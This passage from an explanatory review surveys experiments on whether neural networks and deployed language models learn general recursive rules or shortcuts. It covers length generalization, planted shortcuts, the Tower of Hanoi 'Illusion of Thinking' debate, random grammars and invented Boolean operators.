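The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Nobody can measure the length in bits of the shortest description of what a trained network does, and the usual training algorithm may not find the shortest rule. The theorem identifies a way networks could fail, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

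### Longer traces

Yang and colleagues trained both learners on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

| Trace length as a multiple of the training limit | Isolated subproblems | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

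At 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the ordinary chain of thought was right 14.2% of the time and the recursive model 99.6%. Guessing a single-digit answer would be right 10% of the time. The recursive model lost accuracy only on the longest traces, partly because some of their subproblems were longer than any in training. Excluding those cases raises its accuracy in the last row to 85.0%. In a second test, on recursion deeper than the training limit of 10, the ordinary chain of thought lost accuracy more gradually, while the recursive model's accuracy stayed high.

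The way these networks represent position could also explain the collapse. They learn a vector for each input position during training. The full-trace learner saw few or no positions much beyond 595, so it had no chance to learn useful vectors for them. The recursive model restarts its position count in each new context, so it rarely goes beyond familiar positions. A network that had learned the right rule could therefore still fail on long traces, and the length results alone can't distinguish this failure from reliance on shortcuts.

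### Planted shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built six training sets in which some signal in the full trace always matched the answer. The test problems had the same form, but the signal no longer matched, so a network that had learned the signal would give a specific, predictable wrong answer.

One set used expressions of the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a nested expression with value z. In training, Y was always z − z⁴ modulo 10, so the final answer was always z. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A network that has the whole trace in its context can skip the arithmetic and copy the 3 from where Z returned it. The recursive model's outermost context contains only the 1 and the 2, so it has to add them. At test time, Y was random. If Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but the copying rule still gives 3.

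The full-trace learner was right on 7.0% of these test problems and gave the copied value on 92.7%, while the recursive model was right on 87.3%. In another set, the task was to decide whether a sum is even. In training, the answer always matched whether the final token was at an even or odd position in the trace. When this pattern no longer held, the full-trace learner still gave the answer that matched the position 90.3% of the time. Across all six sets, its accuracy was at least 99.7% on problems like those in training and between 0.3% and 14.7% when the signal no longer matched the answer. The recursive model's accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 99.7%.

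These errors are strong evidence that the networks had learned shortcuts, since random errors would not keep matching the planted value. But Yang and colleagues chose signals that were available to only one of the two learners. They also left out a variant in which the outermost context revealed the hidden value, because the recursive model could learn that shortcut too. Isolation therefore protects only against shortcuts that lie outside the current subproblem. The planted signals were also perfect predictors in training, and it is unclear how often ordinary data contains signals that reliable.

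A similar failure has occurred without anyone planting it. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. It solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it played exactly the moves of the algorithm that generated its training data. Yet it failed on a board one move from solved, giving its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no such starting boards, or at most a couple. But every training solution passes through a board one move from solved just before it ends. The network solved that position at the end of a long game but failed when it started there, much like the subproblem in Yang and colleagues'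 theorem.

### The "mirage" and the objection from size

Zhao and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from experiments of this kind, calling chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage that vanishes outside the training distribution. Their tasks apply two operations in a row to a short string of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. There are four possible pairs of operations. Networks trained on three pairs scored 100% on those pairs. On the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, they produced a fully correct chain 0.01% of the time. The intermediate string was always right, but the final answer almost never was. After the first step, the networks seem to have continued with a pair from training.

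Results from tiny networks may not hold for large ones, so Zhao and colleagues trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found similar behavior throughout. They saw the same trends when they fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Chang and colleagues likewise found that model size made little difference on their tasks built from random tables. For two-step tasks, the number of examples required grew roughly as the number of possible values to the power 2.1 to 2.3, whether the model had 68 million parameters or 1.5 billion. At that rate, going from 50 values to 200 takes about twenty times as many examples.

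The narrow training data is probably a better objection to these experiments than the networks' parameter count. Even the 3-billion-parameter network was trained only on letter puzzles, and with three pairs out of four to learn from, three separate routines fit the data as well as two reusable operations do. A commercial model has been trained on a vast number of operations in a vast number of combinations. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on three pairs doesn't answer this objection, because it tests what narrow training does to the model rather than what the model could already do. The networks also quickly learned the missing kind of problem when Zhao and colleagues added it as about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The experiments are good evidence that narrow training produces narrow rules at every model size tested, but poor evidence that the written reasoning of broadly trained models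 is a mirage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test question lies from the hidden training data of a commercial model.

### Networks that learned general rules

Lake and Baroni returned to their own challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), training a standard transformer on a long series of miniature languages. In each language, the network saw a few commands with their correct outputs and then had to carry out new commands. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorizing them was useless, and training rewarded learning how to combine meanings found in the examples.

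Lake and Baroni gave a test of this kind to 25 people, using invented words that stood for colored circles or for ways of arranging them. People got about 81% right and the network about 82%, with similar mistakes. Lake and Baroni had trained the network to reproduce some human biases. On the "jump" version of SCAN, which the networks of 2018 had failed, the new method made errors less than 1% of the time. It still failed completely on SCAN's longer commands. The training had varied the meanings of words far more than the length of the outputs, and the network likewise generalized better to new meanings than to longer outputs.

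Variety can also come from a large number of tasks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built tasks from a set of modules, each a table of weights. For each task, they added a few tables together to make a small network whose outputs the learner had to reproduce. With 16 modules, combined up to three at a time, the learner's predictions on held-out combinations had an R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. This held for all six ways the researchers described the task to the learner, including one that gave only examples. Bigger learners did better, although they also had more room to memorize.

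The same bias toward short rules that causes shortcuts may explain this. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed for the general rule grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorizing every combination requires capacity that grows exponentially with the number of modules per task. Listing three combinations, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, takes little capacity, but when there are thousands, the general rule is much shorter than the list. However, most of these learners were multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. Their tasks also add modules together without nesting them, so the result doesn't apply to recursion depth.

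Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study nesting directly in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. (Chenxiao Yang and David McAllester also worked on the study of isolated subproblems.) They designed a small programming language, MicroPy, that can express any computation, and trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to run programs in it. The prompt contains the program's function definitions. At each step the network either looks up a definition or a value, or replaces one expression with a simpler one. A separate mechanism then deletes the working of any finished subcomputation and keeps its result.

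The training programs were random and meaningless, and none ran for more than 128 steps. Xu and colleagues tested the network on 252 programs written by people, which copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers, and solved or checked small logic problems. The network predicted every token correctly in runs of up to 7,552 steps. The addition program defines exclusive "or" through nested if-statements, so the network was applying an operator from a definition in its prompt.

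This is the clearest case of a standard transformer learning a general procedure from examples. But the figure of about 60 times the training length refers to the whole run. The network's input never exceeded about 2,200 tokens, well within the 4,096 it had trained on, and each prediction was one small step of a familiar type. Xu and colleagues also trained only one network, using hundreds of billions of tokens.

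### What made the general rule win

Training coverage mattered in nearly all of these experiments. Redhardt and colleagues give the most exact requirement, which is that every module must occur somewhere in training and no group of modules may occur only with one another. Adding more examples of the same few combinations does not make up for poor coverage, and *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports the same for image classifiers. An early example was "turn left" on SCAN, where the action had appeared in many commands but the phrase had not.

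Shortcuts also have to fail during training, or at least be more complex than the real rule. Lake and Baroni achieved this by changing the meanings of words. Yang and colleagues did it by hiding the text that could contain a shortcut. Their theorem suggests that including each subproblem on its own in the training set would also help. A rule that reads the whole trace must then also solve the isolated subproblems, so the gap in length that the theorem requires can't arise. This removes only one cause of failure, because a learner can still settle on a bad rule that is no shorter than the good one.

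The order in which a network fills in its answer can affect which rule it applies, even when its weights stay the same. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) trained a 350,000-parameter masked diffusion model, a type of model that can fill in the blanks of a text in any order, to add 32-digit numbers. These problems are hard when a carry passes through many columns. When the model filled in the digits from right to left, so that each carry was available when needed, it solved every test problem, including those with carries across 28 or more columns. When it filled in its most confident digit first, as such models usually do, it solved 99.2% of those long-carry problems.

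Training that favored confident predictions widened the gap. One network trained this way scored 90.8% on the same problems when it wrote the digits in its preferred order and 100% when it wrote them from right to left. In 751 cases it wrote the digit at the end of a carry chain before any digit in the chain. Each time it guessed the carry from that one column, and 310 of the guesses were wrong. The network could do the addition, but its preferred order let it write digits before it had the information they depended on. Kim and No also tested LLaDA-8B, a pretrained language model of this type, on 200 long-carry additions. It failed on 8.5% in its usual order and on none from right to left.

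A network also needs enough steps of computation. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained transformers that apply a single block of layers repeatedly and write no intermediate text. One task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Accuracy rose abruptly from chance once the number of repetitions matched the number of links to follow. It held up on paths longer than those in training, where transformers with a fixed number of layers barely generalized. The design supplied some of the task's structure, because each point could attend only to its neighbors, much as the 280-parameter network for Boolean formulas had its depth-counting built in. Chen's networks had no such help on nested Boolean logic, where they did about as well as, but no better than, ordinary transformers with at least four times as many parameters.

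The experiments differ on whether to train on intermediate steps. Xu and colleagues supervised every step, but Chen found that supervision at every repetition made the wider networks worse on longer paths. The likely reason is that Xu and colleagues' network could compute the correct output of each step from the text it was given, whereas Chen's networks had to answer before information had crossed the graph, which rewards guessing.

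Even Xu and colleagues' interpreter depended on its designers anticipating two patterns that sparser training data would miss, and including both in the main training set. Training on data that lacked them led to errors. In one case, every function in the training data took at least one argument. When the resulting network ran a program containing a function with no arguments, it made 7 wrong predictions over 3,544 steps. All 7 were around the calls to that function, and they were enough to make the program fail. In the other case, a program required copying a longer list of stored values than any in the training data, and the network swapped one object's name for another in the middle of an otherwise perfect copy. The main network made neither mistake on the same programs.

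## Tests of recursive tasks on deployed models

Researchers can't keep a kind of problem out of a commercial model's training, but they can choose a task with a short recursive rule and give the model larger and larger versions until it fails. Such a failure is hard to interpret because the model may lack the rule, or it may have the rule and have made one mistake while applying it hundreds of times.

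### The Tower of Hanoi

The most disputed of these tests uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

A recursive procedure solves the puzzle at any size. To transfer n disks, it transfers the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, then transfers the n − 1 disks onto it. The smaller transfers use the same procedure, down to a single disk. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(1) = 1 and M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, the fewest possible. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Each extra disk adds only one level of recursion but roughly doubles the length of the solution, so a test that adds disks mainly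 tests length.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without a long chain of thought, and to OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. A simulator played through the model's list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

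"The Illusion of Thinking" found three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight disks. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the chains got shorter, even though most were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens.

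Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy barely changed. They got the same result on Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, and concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps as well as finding a solution. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because the pseudocode for that puzzle tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search.

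Solution length did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 crossings, and Claude made an error at about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, which would make this a case of pattern reuse. But they had no access to the training data, and River Crossing may also be harder because it offers more choices at each step.

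### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and was written largely by Claude Opus. It argued that the test's design caused the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, but one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the token limit. Failures at 13 disks or more are therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a later version of their paper.

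The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. Lawsen's example is a model that wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there. But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, whereas in the Apple experiments the first illegal move on eight disks typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255.

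Two replications also provide evidence against output length as the main cause of failure. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on up to eight disks. Accuracy collapsed even though no answer reached the 30,000-token limit, but they ran each test only once. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the previous answer ended. This kept every answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

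Lawsen was right to object to the River Crossing results. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team had counted models as failing it. The team dropped those cases but pointed out that its models had mostly failed from three pairs, where a solution exists. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, so the failure at three pairs was specific to certain models. Gemini also solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. These are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can stay with the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time, repeating the same two crossings. Gemini had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings solve the puzzle.

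Lawsen also objected to scoring models on a complete list of moves, and instead asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In the few trials Lawsen ran, the models nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. So they could state the general procedure, but they may have recalled it from training rather than worked it out. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues note that the training data probably contains many solutions. A correct program also doesn't explain why the same model can't carry out the procedure move by move.

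### Slips and missing procedures

Suppose a model uses the correct procedure and gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves. Its chance of completing n moves without an error is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

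A model that has learned the procedure but makes an error on one move in a thousand would still fail the ten-disk puzzle almost two-thirds of the time. A small gain in reliability can also look like a new ability. In the table, raising accuracy per move from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the success rate on ten disks from 36% to 90%.

The Apple results, however, don't fit a constant, independent chance of error on each move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. If that means 95%, it got about 99.8% of its moves right, and at that rate it should have solved eight disks about 66% of the time, but it almost never did. Its first error also came before move 50 on twelve disks but after move 100 on ten, and a constant error rate would not make errors come earlier in a larger puzzle. Random choice among likely tokens doesn't explain the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues made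 DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

Something therefore makes each step less reliable in a longer task. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that this can happen without any failure of reasoning. In a repetitive task, attention has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones, and it does so slightly wrongly each time. If these small errors mostly push in the same direction, their total grows in proportion to the length c of the task. The model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. The resulting formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, it reduces to

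accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r set to 0.0001 for illustration, accuracy is over 99.9% at length 31, 63% at length 100 and 14% at length 255. Accuracy stays flat and then drops steeply, much as in the Apple experiments, although the procedure does not change.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. One task was nested arithmetic, in which the model repeatedly multiplies a number by one listed value and adds another. The formula fitted all three models well on this task, and they report that assuming constant, independent errors fitted their data poorly. The formula failed completely in one other case, which they attribute to additional effects. Because the formula has two adjustable numbers, it can fit many falling curves, and a version in which errors grow only with the square root of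 the length fitted about as well. The data are good evidence that errors build up gradually, but weaker evidence for this particular mechanism.

### Carrying out a given plan

Another way to separate planning from execution is to give the model both the plan and all the facts it needs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. They then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Without writing out steps, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

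Accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each update against the model's own previous total, so that an old mistake did not count twice. Suspecting that models imitate their own errors, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more wrong totals in the record, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct record but got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought were unaffected, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

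In a second experiment, the models had to add many words' values in one turn. Without written steps, none of those tested could reliably add more than six. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, enough for roughly a 90% chance of a perfect ten-disk solution. But this comparison favors GPT-5, because numbers can be added in any order and a sum has no nesting to track. Sinha and colleagues show that models from 2025 could carry out a simple loop for a long time, which is less demanding than carrying out a recursion.

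Models still fail at the Tower of Hanoi when they are given a record of the current position. In a further test, Su and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulator that accepted one move at a time, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Both models did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They went in loops, and with eight disks they often repeated the move they had made the last time they were in the same position. Their context included every earlier move, so they may have been imitating their past errors, the effect that Sinha and colleagues found.

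About a month later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is fairly small and was used without a long chain of thought. A program made a fresh call to the model for every move. Each call contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The program kept only that move and position from each response and passed them to the next call.

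The program also corrected errors by voting. For each move it collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and it threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. If a share p of the answers is correct and all the wrong ones agree with each other, the correct answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, which leaves a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Without voting, the chance would be effectively zero. The calculation assumes that errors on the same move are independent. That was almost always true, but one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

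The surrounding system supplied the strategy and the memory, divided the task into single moves, and corrected errors. The strategy needs only the current position and the previous move, so no call to the model had to handle nesting. The million correct moves are therefore not evidence that GPT-4.1-mini can carry out a recursive procedure.

The results of Meyerson and colleagues help to explain the collapse in the Apple experiments. The error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. At one error per thousand moves, GPT-4.1-mini would solve eight disks about 77% of the time even without voting, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always failed with the recursive algorithm in its prompt. The difficulty is probably in keeping track of the position and of one's place in the recursion through a long text, and evidently not in applying a rule to an eight-disk position. But the two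 strategies also differ, and a rule that depends only on the current position may be easier to follow than a recursive one.

### Grammars invented for the test

When a model solves a puzzle as famous as the Tower of Hanoi, nobody can rule out that it retrieved the solution from its training data. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on randomly generated context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that build strings by replacing one symbol at a time. The model sees a grammar and a string and has to decide whether the grammar can produce the string. For example, in a small grammar, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become t43, t51, t66 and t72, respectively. This grammar produces only "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the correct answer for "t51 t43 t66 t72" is no. Larger grammars can include recursive rules, in which a symbol appears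 in its own replacement, allowing nesting to any depth.

Petty and colleagues made 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. In April and May 2025, they tested whether eight models could tell which strings belonged to a grammar's language. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1-mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano scored about 54% and three small open models about 48%. This version of the test was fairly easy because the strings outside the language were random sequences instead of near misses.

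Accuracy fell steadily as the grammars grew. When a grammar had close to 500 rules that each turn one symbol into two, every model scored at or below chance. Accuracy also fell as the strings got longer, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

The models' written work shows how they failed. On small grammars and short strings, GPT-4.1-mini could search through the possible derivations and find the right one. On harder problems, the GPT-4.1 models sometimes made mistakes while following a sound method, but increasingly they dropped the method and guessed from surface features such as string length. One model correctly rejected a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a symbol that was not in the grammar. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the answers into derivations and guesses, and checked a sample of its judgments. The share of derivations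 peaked on very short strings and fell quickly as strings got longer.

The number of tokens followed a similar pattern. A standard parsing algorithm's work grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. The models' token counts grew more slowly than the length, peaked at roughly a tenth of the limit and then declined, as they had in the Apple experiments. The same happened with o3 and o4-mini, which suggests that they also switched to guessing. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this because the company hides their reasoning.

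Guessing is understandable on the largest problems, where the full computation is far too long for a chain of thought. A parser that fills in a complete table has to consider 20,825 ways of dividing some part of a 50-symbol string in two, and checking 500 rules for each takes about ten million checks. But the models were already switching to guesses at around ten symbols, where there are only 165 such divisions, and they still had most of their tokens unused. The GPT-4.1 models could describe a general method and apply it to small cases, but they did not keep using it when the work got longer, which is different from lacking a procedure or making a slip while following one.

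Petty and colleagues fine-tuned two small Gemma 3 models on grammars and strings labeled with the correct yes-or-no answer, but accuracy did not measurably improve. The training data included no derivations, so the experiment leaves open whether worked examples would have helped.

### Deeper nesting and code execution in 2026

More recent models can solve deeper problems before they fail. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight models on logical deductions of increasing depth, with two possible answers and reasoning effort set to high where possible. Most models' accuracy fell sharply after depth 10. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate up to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 performed similarly to GPT-5.5 up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. The prompts were well within the length the models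 can handle.

Training may matter more than size for solving long logic problems. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six large models on problems with 4 to 32 steps. All six got worse as the number of steps increased, and GPT-4o was close to chance by 8 steps. A model with only 4 billion parameters that had trained on such problems still got 40% right at 28 steps. The only one of the six that did as well was Qwen3.5-397B, which is roughly a hundred times larger.

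Even shallow nesting can reduce accuracy. *CombEval* (2026) uses counting problems that nest operations one to four deep, such as choosing a group and then choosing from that group. It has 300 problems at each depth, with only ten objects to choose from. Accuracy fell with each added level, though less steeply for GPT-5.5 than for weaker models. Because the problems nest at most four operations, slips over hundreds of steps can't explain the decline. But each added operation also makes the counting harder, so nesting may not be the only cause.

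The position of the first error can help show whether a model slipped or lacks the procedure. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on three kinds of task with 5 to 50 steps. On two of them, accuracy shrank by a constant factor per step, as in the table above. On one of these, a Claude model kept 98.7% of its accuracy with each step, which would leave about 52% after 50 steps. On the third kind, 1,953 of 2,000 attempts failed, and every model made its first error, on average, between the third and fifth steps. Models that go wrong this early and this consistently probably don't have the procedure.

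*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine puzzles. Models reached the highest difficulty levels on puzzles with a strong recursive pattern, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and failed at lower levels on puzzles with many simultaneous constraints. GPT-5 Pro went furthest overall, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Splitting up the work still helps when the model has no room to write out its steps. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested open-weight models on lists of short functions, such as lamp(x) = x + 2, door(x) = lamp(x) + 3 and bell(x) = door(x) + 1. The models had to give the value of bell(4), which is 10, in at most eight tokens. A program could also ask for lamp(4) first, put the answer into the definition of door, and continue through the list, keeping track of the nesting as with the small recursive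 networks. For chains of eight functions, asking for one level per call gave more accurate answers than taking larger steps in all four models where the two methods differed, because each model was almost always right about a single level.

With code execution, a model can use an interpreter to evaluate a nested expression exactly at any depth a test is likely to use. The clearest comparison with and without code execution uses a different kind of task, problems with many interacting conditions. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested models on the same 329 problems with and without Python. With Python, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 51.7% to 72.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.5% to 70.5%.

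Shojaee and colleagues had not allowed tools, arguing that a program would reveal nothing about a model's ability to reason through the steps. That is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can recall a program that solves it. For a newly generated problem, a correct program is some evidence that the model has understood the conditions, because they have to be written into the program exactly. But a model can write such a program without any idea of how to solve the problem itself. More than half of the Claude models' calls to Python ran simple loops that try one possibility after another.

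## Tests with new operators, changed rules and altered puzzles

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi doesn't change its rules, so a model can fail through slips alone. Researchers can instead keep a problem small and change its rules. A model that still applies the usual rules will then give a predictable wrong answer, while a model with a general way of applying definitions should do about as well as before.

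### The Novel Operator Test

The made-up operator BLIF comes from a test that Rao and colleagues built from nine Boolean operators. Four are familiar: AND, OR, IF-THEN and XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Another four have invented names. BLIF is true only when the first input is true and the second is false, TARN only when both are false, and DREM when the two match. QUEX is false only when the first input is false and the second is true. The ninth, ZENT, is XOR under a new name, included to check whether an unfamiliar name alone causes errors.

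Each prompt gives the operator's truth table, the values of the variables and a chain of one to ten operations, bracketed from the left. For example, in (A QUEX B) QUEX C, A might be false, B true and C false. The first step is false QUEX true, which is false. The second is false QUEX false, which is true. A model that treated QUEX as an ordinary IF-THEN would get true from the first step and false from the second, so its final answer would be wrong.

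Rao and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 problems for each operator at each depth. Each cell below gives a model's accuracy on the four familiar operators, then on the four operators other than ZENT that have invented names.

| Model | Depth 2 | Depth 5 | Depth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% / 69% | 99.5% / 99.5% | 100% / 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% / 93% | 97.5% / 98.5% | 99% / 99.5% |
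| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% / 91.5% | 98.5% / 87.5% | 94% / 66% |
| o3-mini | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.5% / 95.5% | 100% / 94% | not tested |

By depth 5, the invented operators did not lower the accuracy of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, but Llama 3.1 70B lost 11 points at depth 5 and 28 points at depths 8 and 9. On QUEX, its accuracy fell to 40% at depth 9, which is worse than guessing.

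The unfamiliar name can't explain Llama's gap, because Llama scored between 92% and 100% on ZENT at depths 6 to 10. Rao and colleagues conclude that the logic of the other operators was the problem. But Llama's wrong answers on QUEX at depth 9 averaged 2 tokens, compared with 340 for its right ones. It mostly failed when it didn't write out the steps, so the gap may depend as much on when Llama showed its working as on the operators.

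### Answers without working

GPT-4o shows the same pattern at a smaller depth. It was perfect at depth 1, dropped sharply at depth 2 and recovered at depth 3. On TARN, its answers at depth 2 averaged 5 tokens and 36% were right. At depth 3 they averaged 321 tokens and 98% were right. Accuracy on two familiar operators, XOR and IF-THEN, also fell to 62% at depth 2, where GPT-4o answered in a single token, so new rules are not the main cause of the drop. GPT-4o often failed when it did two steps in one pass, even though two steps are far below the theoretical limits on a single pass.

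The prompt encouraged this by asking for only "True" or "False". GPT-4o could already follow the definition, since its accuracy on TARN at depth 2 rose from 33% to 100% in a run of 30 problems when Rao and colleagues asked it to show its steps instead.

High scores on short answers can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-4o scored 96% on BLIF at depth 2 with a single token, but always answering "False" would score about 88%, because a BLIF chain of that depth is true for only one of the eight possible inputs. Rao and colleagues also infer that Claude substituted a familiar operator on DREM, because all 14 of its wrong answers at depth 2 matched what a chain of ANDs would give. They may be right, but a chain of two ANDs is false for seven of the eight inputs, so a model that just tended to answer "False" would make nearly the same mistakes.

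GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on how the prompt defined the invented operators. When the prompt used code instead of a table, accuracy on these operators rose from 72.5% to 93.5% at depth 2 but fell from 100% to 72% at depth 1. If the model had fully separated the rule from its notation, its accuracy would not have changed this much.

The largest apparent effect of novelty in the study was an artifact of the limit on output length. At depth 5, with a limit of 256 output tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR and 44% on ZENT, an invented name. It wrote longer answers for ZENT, and the limit cut them off before they reached a conclusion. With 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on ZENT. Other tests of new rules are open to the same error, since unfamiliar material tends to need more working.

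### Correct steps, wrong answer

At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 problems. In each one, its written steps were correct and ended in "True", but it then answered "False". In a separate run with new problems for six of the operators, Rao and colleagues found 34 errors in 300, all of the same kind. The better-known worry about chains of thought is the opposite, that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

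New rules again did not cause the errors. IF-THEN accounted for 8 of the 31 errors and 15 of the 34, while BLIF accounted for none. The errors also did not depend on repeating one operator, since 17 of Claude's 19 errors on chains of mixed operators had the same form.

Rao and colleagues showed Claude each of the 31 chains of its own working in a new conversation and asked what the last step had produced. Claude was right every time, and GPT-4o was right 30 times. When a prompt made Claude name the row of the truth table it was using at each step, it made no errors in 300 problems.

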